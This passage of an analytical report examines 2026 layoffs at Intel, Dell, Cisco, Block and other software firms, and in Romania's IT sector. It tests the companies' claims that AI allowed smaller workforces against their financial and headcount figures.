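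Intel's 2026 layoffs also need a different explanation from its earlier ones, because its business was recovering. CTech's report on the July cuts noted that the data-centre group's revenue had risen 22% in the first quarter. It rose 59% in the second. In the third quarter it rose 78%, and Intel as a whole made a net profit of $3.32 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Companies running AI systems had begun buying more central processors, and Intel could not make enough of them.

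The recovery is uneven. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* that sales in the division that makes PC chips fell 5% in the third quarter, and that Intel expects the PC slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027 because of a worldwide memory shortage. But a weak PC market is a poor explanation for cuts in the data-centre group. Intel said it wanted "the right roles and skills" there, which suggests that it was changing the mix of staff as well as saving money.

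### Dell's third yearly fall of about 10%

Dell had about 97,000 employees on 30 January 2026, down from 108,000 a year earlier and 133,000 in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year*. Over the three years it lost 36,000 people, or 27% of its workforce. That is a larger loss than Oracle's or Meta's, but it drew less attention, probably because Dell never announced it as a single event.

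Dell Technologies (2026) reported record revenue of $113.5 billion for the same twelve months, up 19%, and raised its dividend by 20%, so the company was not in financial trouble. Revenue per employee rose by about a third, from roughly $880,000 to $1.17 million. As at Oracle, this is weak evidence that staff became more productive, because the price of Dell's AI servers includes very expensive chips made by other companies.

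Dell attributed the smaller workforce to reorganizations, limits on outside hiring and other cost-cutting measures. Because of those hiring limits, the reduction of 11,000 includes attrition as well as layoffs.

Severance spending gives a rough idea of the split between layoffs and attrition. Dell spent $569 million on severance during the year, down from $693 million the year before, according to LexisNexis' *Dell workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2026, filing shows*. That is about $52,000 for each of the 11,000 people, compared with $86,000 for each job in Oracle's net decline and almost $150,000 for each person Meta laid off. If Dell's average payment was close to Oracle's, the money would cover about 6,600 people. It would cover more if Dell mostly laid off lower-paid staff or offered less generous terms, so the estimate shows only that attrition could account for a good part of the decline.

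### Dating a fall disclosed in an annual report

An annual report gives a company's headcount on two dates a year apart and comes out some weeks after the second. It does not show when during the year people left, so a layoff tracker that records a drop in headcount has to assign it a date. The easiest choice is the day the report came out.

Layoffs.fyi listed 11,000 layoffs at Dell for 2026, but most of the reduction probably took place in 2025. It was spread over Dell's financial year, which ran from the start of February 2025 to the end of January 2026. If people left at an even pace, about 10,000 of the 11,000 had gone before 2026 began.

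The effect on the yearly comparison is large. Moving 10,000 people back to 2025 would reduce Lee's early-September count for 2026 to about 113,000 and raise his 2025 total to about 133,000. Instead of being 699 people ahead of 2025, 2026 would have been more than 19,000 behind. (The difference would be somewhat smaller if he had already listed some of Dell's layoffs under 2025.)

Changing the date would not solve the whole problem, because Lee seems to have counted Dell's net decline in headcount as layoffs, as he apparently did with Oracle's. Together, the two entries make up about 26% of his 2026 total.

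Intel's financial year ends in late December, which makes its figures easier to assign to a calendar year. But it published its December 2025 headcount in 2026, so a tracker using the publication date would add 23,800 people to the 2026 total, although none of them left that year.

Intel's quarterly restructuring charges, like Oracle's, are a better guide to timing. Intel recorded $1.89 billion of restructuring and other charges in the second quarter of 2025 and only $170 million in the same quarter of 2026, so the main decision dates from spring 2025.

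### Cisco's cuts on a day of record revenue

Cisco's job cuts are easier to date than Intel's or Dell's. On 13 May 2026, the company announced that it would cut fewer than 4,000 jobs and that most notifications would begin the next day. Trackers that list 4,000 may slightly overstate the total, since that figure is an upper limit.

That same day, Cisco (2026) reported record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion and net income of $3.4 billion. Revenue rose 12% from a year earlier and net income rose 35%, according to Tech Monitor. Unlike Oracle and Meta, Cisco sells equipment to the companies building AI data centres, so it earns revenue from their capital spending.

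Chief executive Chuck Robbins explained the cuts as a shift in investment. In a post quoted in Network World's *Cisco to cut nearly 4,000 jobs despite strong growth in AI* (2026), he wrote that Cisco was reducing roles in some areas while investing "in silicon, optics, security, and in our employees' use of AI". Silicon here means Cisco's own networking chips, and optics means the parts that send data through glass fibre as light. Both are used in the networks that connect thousands of AI chips. CRN's *Cisco To Cut Nearly 4,000 Jobs In Restructuring Push Around AI, Security* also names quantum networking as an area of investment.

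Cisco hardly needed the savings to pay for this. If each job costs $300,000 a year, 4,000 cuts would save $1.2 billion a year, about a third of what the company earned in that quarter. The restructuring could cost up to $1 billion, according to Outlook Business, and the savings would take most of a year to cover that. A cost of $1 billion would be $250,000 per job, which is high for severance and suggests that the plan includes other expenses.

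Verdict reports that Robbins also cited stronger competition and a worldwide component shortage. A shortage tends to raise parts prices, which would give even a very profitable manufacturer a reason to hold down other costs.

AI may not explain the cuts as fully as Robbins's post implies. Fortune (2026) notes that Cisco has gone through several restructurings, and a company that regularly removes jobs in older product lines might have cut a similar number without an AI boom. But the list of investments does match what Cisco's customers were buying. Cisco has not published which jobs it removed or how many it created in the growing areas, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money moved there.

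### What the three companies said about AI

None of the three said that AI had taken over the work of the people who left. Intel said it was cutting jobs to lower costs and to reduce layers of management and low-priority projects. It does use AI tools in chip design, and in its second-quarter results it announced a wider agreement with Google Cloud to spread AI through its workforce. Replacement would be most plausible in the November IT layoffs, because AI tools can do some of that work, but Intel said only that those layoffs were part of becoming "a more focused and efficient company".

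Dell linked its cost-cutting to "ongoing business modernization initiatives", a phrase that could include AI, but also new accounting software or the closure of old offices. Robbins came closest to connecting AI with fewer staff when he listed employees' use of AI among Cisco's investments. Such tools might let Cisco manage with fewer people later, but he described them as something the company was still paying for, not as the reason it needed 4,000 fewer employees.

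Cisco's cuts could count as AI-attributed under a broad definition, since Robbins tied them to competing in AI. There would be little basis for including Intel's or Dell's, even though competition from AI chips hurt Intel's business more than Cisco's or Dell's.

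## Block and other software firms that said AI allows smaller teams

Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as his main reason, arguing that a much smaller company with AI tools could do more than the larger one had. Oracle listed AI among several reasons for its cuts, and Microsoft denied that AI had replaced anyone.

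Other software companies linked layoffs to AI too, but they did not all mean the same thing. Between them they made four claims:

- AI does work that employees used to do.
- AI makes the remaining employees faster, so fewer of them can do the same amount.
- The company needs the money for AI.
- AI is changing what customers buy, so the company needs different staff.

A company may need money for AI, or have customers who want something new, even if its employees work as they did before. Claims that AI automates work or makes staff faster are easier to test, because outsiders can look at what the company produces with fewer people.

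### How an AI agent could shrink a team

Suppose a café that uses Square reports that its receipts show the wrong tax on discounted orders. Without AI, an engineer reproduces the error, finds the faulty code, writes a fix and a test, asks a colleague to check the work and releases it. An AI agent can do most of this. It searches the code, makes a change, runs the tests, reads any failures and tries again until the tests pass. An engineer then reviews the result and decides whether to release it.

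Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a May filing that contains a letter to shareholders, reported that an agent called Builderbot was making 15% of the company's code changes almost on its own, with people stepping in only to approve the release. Builderbot and other AI tools also reviewed over 90% of proposed changes in the first two weeks of April.

People still decide what is worth building and settle questions that can't be resolved from the code, such as whether tax is legally due on the price before or after a discount. They also handle the cases the agent gets wrong and answer to customers and regulators if a payment goes missing.

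How many jobs a company can cut this way depends on how much of the working week goes to tasks the agent can speed up. Say the receipt error would take an engineer six hours alone and an hour and a half with an agent. If such tasks fill 40% of the week, the agent reduces them to 10%. That frees 30% of the engineer's time, so a team of ten could do its old work with seven people. The company could also keep all ten and fix more errors.

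### Dorsey's letter

In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey wrote that a significantly smaller team using the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better". He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year and make similar cuts.

Block mainly claims that AI makes its remaining staff faster. The 15% figure for Builderbot is a smaller claim that AI does some of the work itself. Dorsey also wrote that customers would soon build their own features on top of Block's systems.

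He did not say that Block needed the money for AI, and that would have been hard to argue given its accounts. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing services, rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion. Operating income was $1.71 billion, and the company had increased its share buybacks.

Block expected the cuts to cost $450 million to $500 million, mostly in the first quarter, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day. These costs help explain why it made an operating loss of $172 million in a quarter when gross profit grew 27%.

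### The evidence Block offered

Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, set out the company's case in an interview, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). Block had been using its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months. Ahuja said productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September. A lending-risk model that would once have taken a full quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time.

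Even a 40% gain in output per engineer does not justify a cut of this size. At that rate, Block could maintain its output with 71% of its engineers, a cut of 29%. It cut more than 40% of the whole company, including many people who do not write code. Dorsey must have been counting on further improvement, and he did write that the tools were getting better "faster every week".

Figures Block published in May suggest that fewer engineers were producing more code changes in total. By mid-April, code changes per engineer were more than 2.5 times the January level. Part of that increase comes from dividing by fewer engineers. If their number fell by 40%, in line with the company, the per-person figure would have risen 67% with no change in the total. A rise to 2.5 times would then mean that the total grew by half. Without the 15% of changes that Builderbot made, the increase would be a little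 over a quarter.

That would still be a gain for a team that had lost two-fifths of its members. But Block has not published how many engineers it has, and the number of code changes is a poor measure of useful work. Meta found that its number of code changes rose much faster than its output of new features.

Block also reported that incidents per code change were down over 70% from a year earlier, and credited both AI and a broader effort to improve reliability. This is some evidence that engineers were not simply releasing worse code faster, though the rate would also fall if they had begun splitting their work into smaller changes.

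In August, Pulse 2.0 reported that AI agents were helping to write nearly all of Block's code changes, which doesn't mean the agents wrote them alone. The only figure for work that AI did almost alone is Builderbot's 15% in April, and those changes were probably among the simplest.

Ahuja told people who suspected that ordinary over-hiring explained the layoffs to "Look at the data," referring to gross profit per employee. This was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level while the company grew to 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026.

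Most of the doubling expected in 2026 is simply the layoffs. If Block had kept 10,000 employees and met its target of $12.2 billion in gross profit, the figure would have been about $1.2 million. The increase up to 2025 is better evidence, because it came first, but it has other causes too. Block had already been cutting staff, and much of its growth came from lending. In the last quarter of 2025 the part of the business that includes consumer loans provided $384 million of the $561 million increase in gross profit, or 68%. A lender can double its loans without doubling its staff, with or without AI. (AI may have helped Block lend more, as the risk model suggests, but the company has not said by how much.)

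### Over-hiring and layers of managers

Block had 3,835 employees in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, according to Parameter. Dorsey thought this was too many. In a note to staff in late 2023, quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that the company's growth "has far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue". Block then capped its headcount and cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024.

Block cut 931 more jobs in March 2025. Benzinga's *Jack Dorsey Says Block Not 'Replacing Folks With AI'* reports that Dorsey told employees at the time that the company was not "replacing folks with AI". According to Ahuja, Block had already been using goose for about six months. The company was therefore shrinking before Dorsey gave AI as the reason, although the tools may have improved enough in the eleven months after the March cuts to change his mind.

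Block was also planning a different kind of cut just before the February announcement. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported on 7 February that managers were telling hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews.

Dorsey has conceded that Block over-hired during the pandemic, partly because it built separate organizations for Square and Cash App. He said the company corrected this in 2024, and that the over-hiring explanation ignored its expansion into lending, banking and instalment payments. He has a point, since Block's gross profit in 2025 was more than five times its 2019 level, while a workforce of just under 6,000 is about 50% larger than in 2019. Reversing the pandemic hiring would not by itself have let so few people run a business that much larger. AI may be part of the explanation,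 but so may the change in what the business does.

Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported three days after the announcement that critics suspected AI washing. ICCR (2026), a shareholder coalition that campaigns on corporate responsibility, pointed to a three-day staff festival in September 2025, at which Jay-Z performed. The festival added $68.1 million to Block's expenses, about the yearly pay of 200 average employees. This is evidence of loose spending five months before the layoffs, which fits a company with costs to trim, but it doesn't show whether the AI tools work.

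Dorsey has also blamed the company's hierarchy. In the post announcing the cuts, quoted by Fortune (2026), he credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams". By December he was putting more weight on team structure, describing a chain of command that slowed down information and a new model with fewer bosses, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). Amazon's Andy Jassy made much the same argument without crediting AI. At Block, AI and the flatter structure may be connected, because Dorsey's February letter included a plan for an AI model to coordinate the company's operations, which is a large part of what managers do.

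Accounts from employees are scarce. Fortune (2026) profiled a woman who had joined Block to build AI and lost her job a few weeks later. Her case suggests that the cuts reached beyond the work that AI agents were taking over, though a single case is weak evidence.

### Block after the cuts

Block's results since February show no sign of a setback. The company raised its forecast of 2026 gross profit three times, from $12.20 billion to $12.63 billion. In August, Dorsey said Block was developing and releasing products faster with about half the staff, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

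Block's third-quarter gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier, and its adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring costs, rose 92%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending, so it is weak evidence of how AI affected the people who build the products.

Block's quarterly spending on product development fell 11% from a year earlier, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), which concludes that AI is filling the gap left by staff. That may be so, but 11%, or about $79 million, is a small reduction for a company that removed more than 40% of its jobs. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or at least $200 million a quarter, so product development would account for well under half of the savings. Either most of the savings came from other departments,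 or Block spent part of what it saved by cutting engineers on higher pay and AI tools. Block's published evidence that AI allows smaller teams is mostly about engineering.

Ahuja said in March that Block had no fixed limit on headcount and would keep hiring in sales and AI engineering. It had already expanded its field sales team in the first quarter, while it was laying off thousands of other employees. Persuading restaurant owners to change payment systems still seems to require salespeople. The hiring is for different work from the jobs Block cut, so it doesn't reverse the layoffs.

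Block began a second round of layoffs on 4 November, the day after it reported its third-quarter results. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, relaying a Business Insider report, lists the affected departments as customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Block has not disclosed how many people are affected. In February, Dorsey had defended making one deep cut, arguing that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale".

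The internal notice for the November round did not mention AI by name, but it referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" while employees concentrated on more complex work. This comes closer to claiming that AI does the work than most of what Dorsey wrote in February. The jobs involved, answering customers and checking transactions, are also the kind for which that claim is easiest to believe.

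Block now also has a commercial interest in the claim that AI allows smaller teams. By mid-November it had launched a product, Builderlab, to sell its internal AI tools to other companies, and Dorsey said the opportunity was far larger than Block itself. A company that has halved its staff and kept growing is a good advertisement for such tools. Dorsey may believe the claim, but buyers and shareholders should want to see the number of engineers and a measure of finished products as well as code changes per head.

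### Salesforce and Cloudflare: AI does the work

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were answering many customer questions.

Customer support suits AI agents better than most office work does. When a customer asks how to reset a password, the agent looks up the account, finds the relevant help page, replies and closes the case. If it can't solve the problem, it passes the case to a person. Employees still handle unusual faults, angry customers and decisions that cost money. Each case is separate and has a clear end, so a company can count how many the agent finished alone. If it finishes half of them, employees' hours fall by less than half, because the remaining cases are harder.

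Salesforce cut 4,000 support jobs but moved some of the employees to other departments, so the figure is not a count of layoffs. It also dates from 2025 and does not belong in the 2026 totals. Salesforce, like Block, sells the AI tools it credits for the reduction.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, made a similar claim in May 2026. It cut 20% of its staff just after reporting record revenue, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said AI had made an entire category of workers obsolete, according to Angelo (2026), in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*.

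### Monday.com, GitLab and Atlassian: money and customers

Three other software companies put more weight on investment or changes in their market. The table compares their claims with those of Block, Salesforce and Cloudflare. A dash means the claim was not prominent in the company's explanation.

| Company | AI does the work | AI makes staff faster | Money is needed for AI | AI is changing what customers buy |
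|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | In part | Yes | – | In part |
| Salesforce | Yes | – | – | – |
| Cloudflare | Yes | – | – | – |
| Monday.com | Denied | Yes in the spring, denied in July | Yes | Yes |
| GitLab | Denied | Denied | Yes | Yes |
| Atlassian | – | – | Yes | – |

Monday.com, an Israeli company that makes project-management software, announced in July that it would cut about 620 jobs (20% of its workforce), around 350 of them in Israel. Co-founder Eran Zinman told staff that competing in the AI era required a fundamentally different organization, but insisted that the company was not replacing people with AI, according to The Next Web's *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce*. Globes' *monday.com to lay off 620, as it adapts to AI* reports that the company also denied that the move was a short-term way to cut costs or the product of AI efficiency. The company said it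 would put the money into its people, products and AI.

That denial fits poorly with what Monday.com had told investors a few months earlier. The Information reports that in autumn 2025 the company was discussing expanding its workforce by 20% in 2026. In February it lowered the growth forecast to the mid-teens. After the first quarter it expected headcount to stay "largely flat", citing productivity gains from AI.

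These percentages imply that Monday.com had about 3,050 employees at the start of the year and originally planned to grow to about 3,650. The layoffs leave it with about 2,500, over 1,000 fewer than planned. A layoff tracker could count only about half of that gap. The company says AI is why it stopped growing, yet it also says AI efficiency played no part in its decision to shrink.

A more convincing reason for Monday.com's job cuts is that customers can now make a basic task board themselves. UC Today's *monday.com Cuts 20% of Its Workforce* reports that in February two CNBC reporters who could not code used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a working one before lunch. A large company would need much more from its software, including security and support, but a firm that sells task boards still has to offer something a customer cannot make in a morning. Monday.com now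 sells AI agents that do some of the tasks on the board.

GitLab's software lets programmers store code and work on it together. Its chief executive, Bill Staples, announced a restructuring in GitLab (2026), a letter to customers and investors dated 11 May. He described it as "not an AI optimization or cost cutting exercise" and promised to reinvest most of the savings, The Next Web reports. The size of the cut had not been settled in May, when GitLab had about 2,580 employees by its last count and was inviting volunteers to leave. The Next Web's *GitLab cuts 7% of workforce and flattens management* gave the figure as 7% that month, but in June GitLab put it at 14%, or about 350 people.

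Staples's case depends on how GitLab's customers use its product. A human programmer might save new code a few times a day, but an AI agent can do so constantly, and a customer may run many agents at once. According to Iyer's *GitLab lays off 14% of staff in restructuring*, Staples said this traffic was straining systems beyond what they were designed to handle. AI has changed what customers want from the product, so GitLab needs money for infrastructure.

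The figures are consistent with this account. GitLab's quarterly revenue had risen 23% to $264.2 million, and managers said most of the savings would go into research and AI products, Techzine reports. The restructuring will cost $30 million to $35 million, or up to $100,000 for each job, according to The Next Web's *GitLab to cut 14% of staff and exit 22 countries*. The company is also leaving 22 countries. Employees there are losing their jobs because of where they live, regardless of what AI can do, which supports Staples's denial that automation was the reason.

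Atlassian, the Australian company that makes the project-tracking software Jira, cut staff in March. It told employees that it was restructuring to "self-fund" more investment in AI and in sales to large businesses, and to reach steady profits sooner under standard accounting rules (Atlassian, 2026). It addressed whether AI was replacing the roles by stressing what people and AI can do together.

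Atlassian could probably have paid for more AI without the layoffs. Its cloud revenue was growing by more than 25% a year, and its accounting losses came largely from paying staff in shares, not from a shortage of cash. But extra spending on AI and sales would have delayed the steady profits it wanted, and a smaller payroll helps offset that spending. How much the layoffs saved, and how Atlassian split that money between AI and sales, would show how far AI was the reason for them.

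## Romania: more than 2,500 IT jobs lost

Romania reportedly lost more than 2,500 IT jobs in the 2026 layoffs, but nobody appears to have published who compiled that figure, which months it covers or which companies it includes. Documented cases for 2026 account for less than half of it. Most of Romania's IT industry works for foreign owners or clients, so a restructuring planned in Texas or London can cut jobs in Bucharest.

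### What the documented cases add up to

Oracle made the largest documented cut. Eurofound, the European Union agency that studies working conditions, lists up to 526 dismissals at four Oracle companies in its database of large restructurings (*Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania*, 2026). The dismissals were announced on 25 June and due to finish by the end of September. Endava, a London-based company that writes software for other businesses, followed in November. About 300 people, or 7.5% of its Romanian staff, were to leave within weeks (Negrea, *O mare companie de IT din România concediază sute de angajați*, 2026).

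The online retailer eMAG cut about 300 people in the spring, roughly 3% of its workforce. Eurofound's *eMAG, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026) classifies the case under retail. Most of the jobs were in showrooms, several of which eMAG was closing, and in content processing, so few were IT jobs in the ordinary sense. The dates are unreliable, since the entry lists the cuts as ending on 30 April, before they were announced on 20 May.

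| Employer | Announced | Jobs in Romania | Share of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 25 June 2026 | Up to 526 | 21% |
| Endava | November 2026 | About 300 | 12% |
| eMAG | Spring 2026 | About 300 | 12% |
| Total | – | About 1,126 | 45% |
| Total without eMAG | – | About 826 | 33% |

If the figure of 2,500 was circulating before November, it cannot include the jobs lost at Endava, and those lost at Oracle and eMAG together account for only a third of it.

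Some employers cut jobs in Romania, but no local figure has been published. Playtika, an Israeli maker of mobile games, announced 500 to 520 layoffs worldwide in January, some of them in Romania, according to Eurofound (2026). Microsoft's July 2026 layoffs would also add to the count if any were in Romania. Aumovio, a car-technology company spun off from Continental, had about 1,800 employees in Romania at the end of 2024. Eurofound's *Aumovio, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025) describes cuts there that run until the end of 2026. Like eMAG, Aumovio would count only under a broad definition of IT.

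Small firms could make up part of the rest. Romania had 45,467 IT companies in 2023, and more than 96% of them had fewer than ten employees, according to *Impactul industriei IT&C asupra economiei românești 2024* (2024), a report from ANIS, the association of software and IT services employers. A firm of eight people that dismisses three will not appear in a database of large restructurings, and the national press is unlikely to report it.

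The total may also include layoffs from 2025. Oracle announced 404 dismissals in Romania in November 2025, and Microsoft announced 138 that July. Adding both brings the documented cases to about 1,670. In the north-eastern city of Iași, employers notified the labour inspectorate in 2025 that they intended to lay off nearly 1,500 people, mostly in software, according to Informat.ro. Amazon's development centre there accounted for hundreds of them. Including Iași brings the total well above 2,500, even allowing for some double counting, but that total covers about a year and a half.

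### Jobs that depend on decisions made abroad

Edward Crețescu, the president of ANIS, told a conference in 2025 that 75% to 80% of the industry was outsourcing and only 10% to 15% developed its own products (Ernst, *ANIS: Romania's IT industry is 75%-85% outsourcing*). Subsidiaries of multinationals do some of this outsourcing work, employing Romanian engineers and support staff to serve the rest of the group. Service companies such as Endava do the rest, selling their employees' time to clients. In both cases, whoever decides whether the work continues is usually in another country.

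Local results may have had little to do with Oracle's decision to cut about 500 jobs in Romania. Its three main subsidiaries there had combined revenue of about 1.79 billion lei (€355 million) in 2025, up 7.5%, and employed 4,288 people at the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *Oracle cuts about 500 jobs in Romania as AI restructuring rolls on* (2026). Their revenue per employee was about €83,000, compared with $478,000 for Oracle as a whole. The gap suggests that they earn most of their money by working for the rest of Oracle rather than selling to customers. If so, their revenue depends largely on how much work the group sends them and what it pays for that work, and revenue growth in 2025 gave their staff little protection.

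The same companies made a combined loss of 34.8 million lei in 2025, after a small profit in 2024. The loss may be partly a result of the layoffs rather than a reason for them. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025) reports that the 404 people dismissed in the first round were due three to twelve months' pay, depending on length of service. If they received an average of seven and a half months' pay at the sector's average gross salary of about 15,000 lei a month, their severance would come to about 45 million lei. That is more than the loss, though the companies may have charged some of it to 2026.

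Oracle attributed its 2025 cuts to a shift of resources towards cloud services, infrastructure and AI. For the June 2026 round, Eurofound cites an internal review of team structures meant to reduce duplication. A former employee told the newspaper Ziarul Financiar that the June cuts were part of a restructuring decided on in Oracle's previous financial year, and that managers had drawn up the list of names as early as spring. The employee also said more cuts might follow. Oracle's worldwide headcount decline of 21,000 covers the year to 31 May, so the 526 June job cuts are in addition to it.

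The two rounds together cover up to 930 jobs, about 21% of the roughly 4,400 people Oracle employed in Romania in November 2025. That is more than the 13% fall in its worldwide headcount, but the worldwide figure is net of hiring and covers a different period.

Other multinationals have also cut a larger share of their staff in a host country than across the whole company. Microsoft dismissed 138 of its 1,558 employees in Romania (9%), including software engineers and project managers, according to Eurofound's *Microsoft, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025). That month it announced 9,000 layoffs worldwide, about 4% of its staff. In May 2026, Meta put about 350 jobs at risk in Ireland. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that this would leave fewer than 1,500 people there, so the cut is nearly a fifth of Meta's Irish workforce, twice the share it cut worldwide.

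But the percentage of staff a company cuts worldwide is a poor guide to what will happen in any one country. Eurofound's *Big tech dismissals*, a study of an earlier wave of layoffs, found that Microsoft planned to cut 5% of its staff worldwide, 5% in Ireland and 10% in France.

Foreign employers also bring jobs. The Diplomat Bucharest reports that Deutsche Bank's technology centre in Romania has doubled its staff over five years and aimed to hire 200 specialists in 2026. Those hires would equal nearly two-fifths of the jobs lost in Oracle's June round, though the people who lost them could not necessarily do the new work.

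Severance terms also vary between employers. In the June round, Oracle again offered three to twelve months' pay, plus two months of paid notice without having to work, according to StartupCafe's *Oracle face concedieri în România* (2026). Microsoft offered half a month's pay for each year of service. An employee with twelve years' service would get twelve months' pay at Oracle and six at Microsoft.

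The lower pay that attracted multinationals to Romania also makes it cheaper for them to leave. Even Oracle's severance terms cost it relatively little there. Twelve months' pay at the sector's average salary is about €36,000, less than half of the $86,000 that Oracle spent worldwide for each net job cut.

### Demand, taxes, wages and AI

Endava provides the most direct evidence of weak demand. A company that sells its engineers' time earns nothing from employees who are between projects, or "on the bench", but still has to pay them. Endava told employees that about 600 people were on the bench. Many had been there for over a year, and some for 18 months, because the company could not find work that matched their skills and experience.

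Endava wants to reduce the bench from about 5% of its staff to under 2%. If 600 people are 5% of the workforce, the total is 12,000, about three times Endava's Romanian staff, so the 600 may be a worldwide figure. Keeping 300 people idle for a year at the sector's average salary would cost at least 54 million lei, or nearly €11 million.

Other service companies have lost business. Turnover at Randstad Digital Romania fell 23.2% in 2025, to 83.4 million lei, and the company made its first loss in 18 years, according to *Randstad Digital Romania Ends 2025 with first Loss in 18 Years* (2026). In a 2025 statement published by Outsourcing Today, *Mihai Filip, OVES Enterprise*, the head of OVES Enterprise, a Cluj software company with more than 200 employees, said clients were cutting budgets and freezing projects. The statement also cites a forecast from Accelerance, an outsourcing consultancy,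 that rates in Eastern Europe would fall by as much as 9%.

Employers put more emphasis on tax. Romania used to exempt many IT workers from income tax, which let companies offer good take-home pay at a lower cost. Of the ANIS members surveyed in August and September 2025, 62% named tax changes, above all the end of the exemption, as the main negative influence on the size of their teams that year, according to Outsourcing Today's *ANIS Sentiment Survey 2025*. If a worker starts paying a 10% tax on previously exempt income, the employer has to raise pay by about 11% to keep take-home pay the same.

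Falling prices could do more damage to companies than the tax change. ANIS estimated that losing the exemption would reduce companies' profitability by between 8.8% and 17.6%, though it has reason to stress the effects of a tax rise that it wants the government to offset. A company with revenue of €100 and costs of €90 makes a profit of €10. If ANIS's figures mean a percentage fall in profit, the tax change would reduce that to between €8.20 and €9.10. A 9% fall in prices, the top of a forecast range, would reduce it to €1 unless the company cut its costs.

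High wages make both problems worse. Staff costs in IT and telecommunications reached 45 billion lei in 2024, or 38.4% of turnover, the highest share of any sector in Romania, according to Outsourcing Today's *ANIS industry study*. The OVES statement also mentions aggressive competition from India. But multinationals do not leave a country just because wages are rising, and Romanian engineers still cost much less than American ones. Wages and taxes help explain why a company might cut jobs in Romania instead of in a cheaper country, but they are a weaker explanation for why it is cutting jobs at all.

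AI could reduce employment in Romania even if no Romanian company automates its own work. A German client whose programmers get more done with AI agents may stop using an outside team, or expect to pay less for it. Accelerance gave AI and automation as one reason for lower rates, along with budget cuts. In November 2026, the minister in charge of digitalization, Bogdan Dumitru, said a small team could now create what had once required a company with many employees, according to Income Magazine's *Bogdan Dumitru*. He also said only 5% of Romanian companies used AI. If that figure is right, most of AI's effect on IT jobs so far has probably come through foreign clients and owners.

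The individual cases offer little evidence that AI directly replaced workers. Oracle has not connected its general statement about AI and its workforce to any job in Romania. Endava lacked suitable projects, a problem AI may have worsened. eMAG blamed weaker consumer spending, although it also planned to spend 200 million lei on AI in 2026. Its content-processing jobs are the most likely to have gone to software, because language models can write and sort product descriptions. Informat.ro lists automation and AI among the causes of the job losses in Iași, along with trouble in the European car industry, which buys a lot of software from Romania.

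Romania also lost IT jobs before AI agents could do much. The sector shrank by more than 10,000 employees in 2023. Ten large employers accounted for about 2,000 of those losses, after adding 2,600 employees the year before, according to Romania Insider (2024). Of the ten, Ericsson's Romanian company lost the most people, 584, followed by Amazon's development centre. Romania Insider attributed the decline to weak demand from clients short of money. The share of IT and telecom employers surveyed by PwC in Romania that expected to cut staff then rose from zero in January 2024 to 45% in early 2025 (Revista Cariere's *Val de concedieri în acest an*).

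Weak demand and restructurings decided abroad therefore explain the documented cases best. AI probably contributes to both, since it affects what clients will pay for and where multinationals invest, but nothing published so far makes it possible to isolate its share. *Alertă în industria românească de IT* (Barză, 2026) reaches a similar view. It includes the claim that whole occupations are being replaced, but adds that AI is not the only cause.

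### Fewer openings for beginners

ANIS's executive director, Corina Vasile, expects the industry to keep growing, though more slowly, and layoffs to continue as some jobs disappear and others appear. The new openings are mainly in AI and cybersecurity. Layoff counts do not include people looking for a first job in IT. Capital's *Piața muncii are nevoie de tineri* reports that industry representatives are alarmed by a collapse in the hiring of juniors, people with little or no experience. Barză also describes frozen pay and few chances for juniors, after more than twenty years in which IT companies kept hiring.

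IT hiring also fell in the first half of 2026, according to *IT tops sectors in Romania with highest salaries despite layoffs* (2026), a summary of figures from the job site eJobs. Juniors would be badly placed in a slowdown even without AI, because a company that has experienced engineers without a project has little reason to train a beginner. Endava's November cuts also affected young people it had already recruited through a programme called EndavaX.

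AI probably adds to the problem. Beginners have usually learned on small, well-defined tasks, such as fixing a minor error or writing a test, which are the tasks AI agents do best. An outsourcing company also has to persuade clients to pay for a junior's time, which is harder when clients can give the same task to an agent.

Vasile wants the state to help pay for junior hires, for example through vouchers. Vouchers would make beginners cheaper to hire, so they could help where an employer has work but would rather give it to software or an experienced worker. They would help much less where a company cannot find projects for its current engineers. ANIS has an interest in the proposal because it represents the employers who would receive the money. However, training juniors is expensive, and they can leave for a competitor once trained.

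### The losses beside total employment and pay

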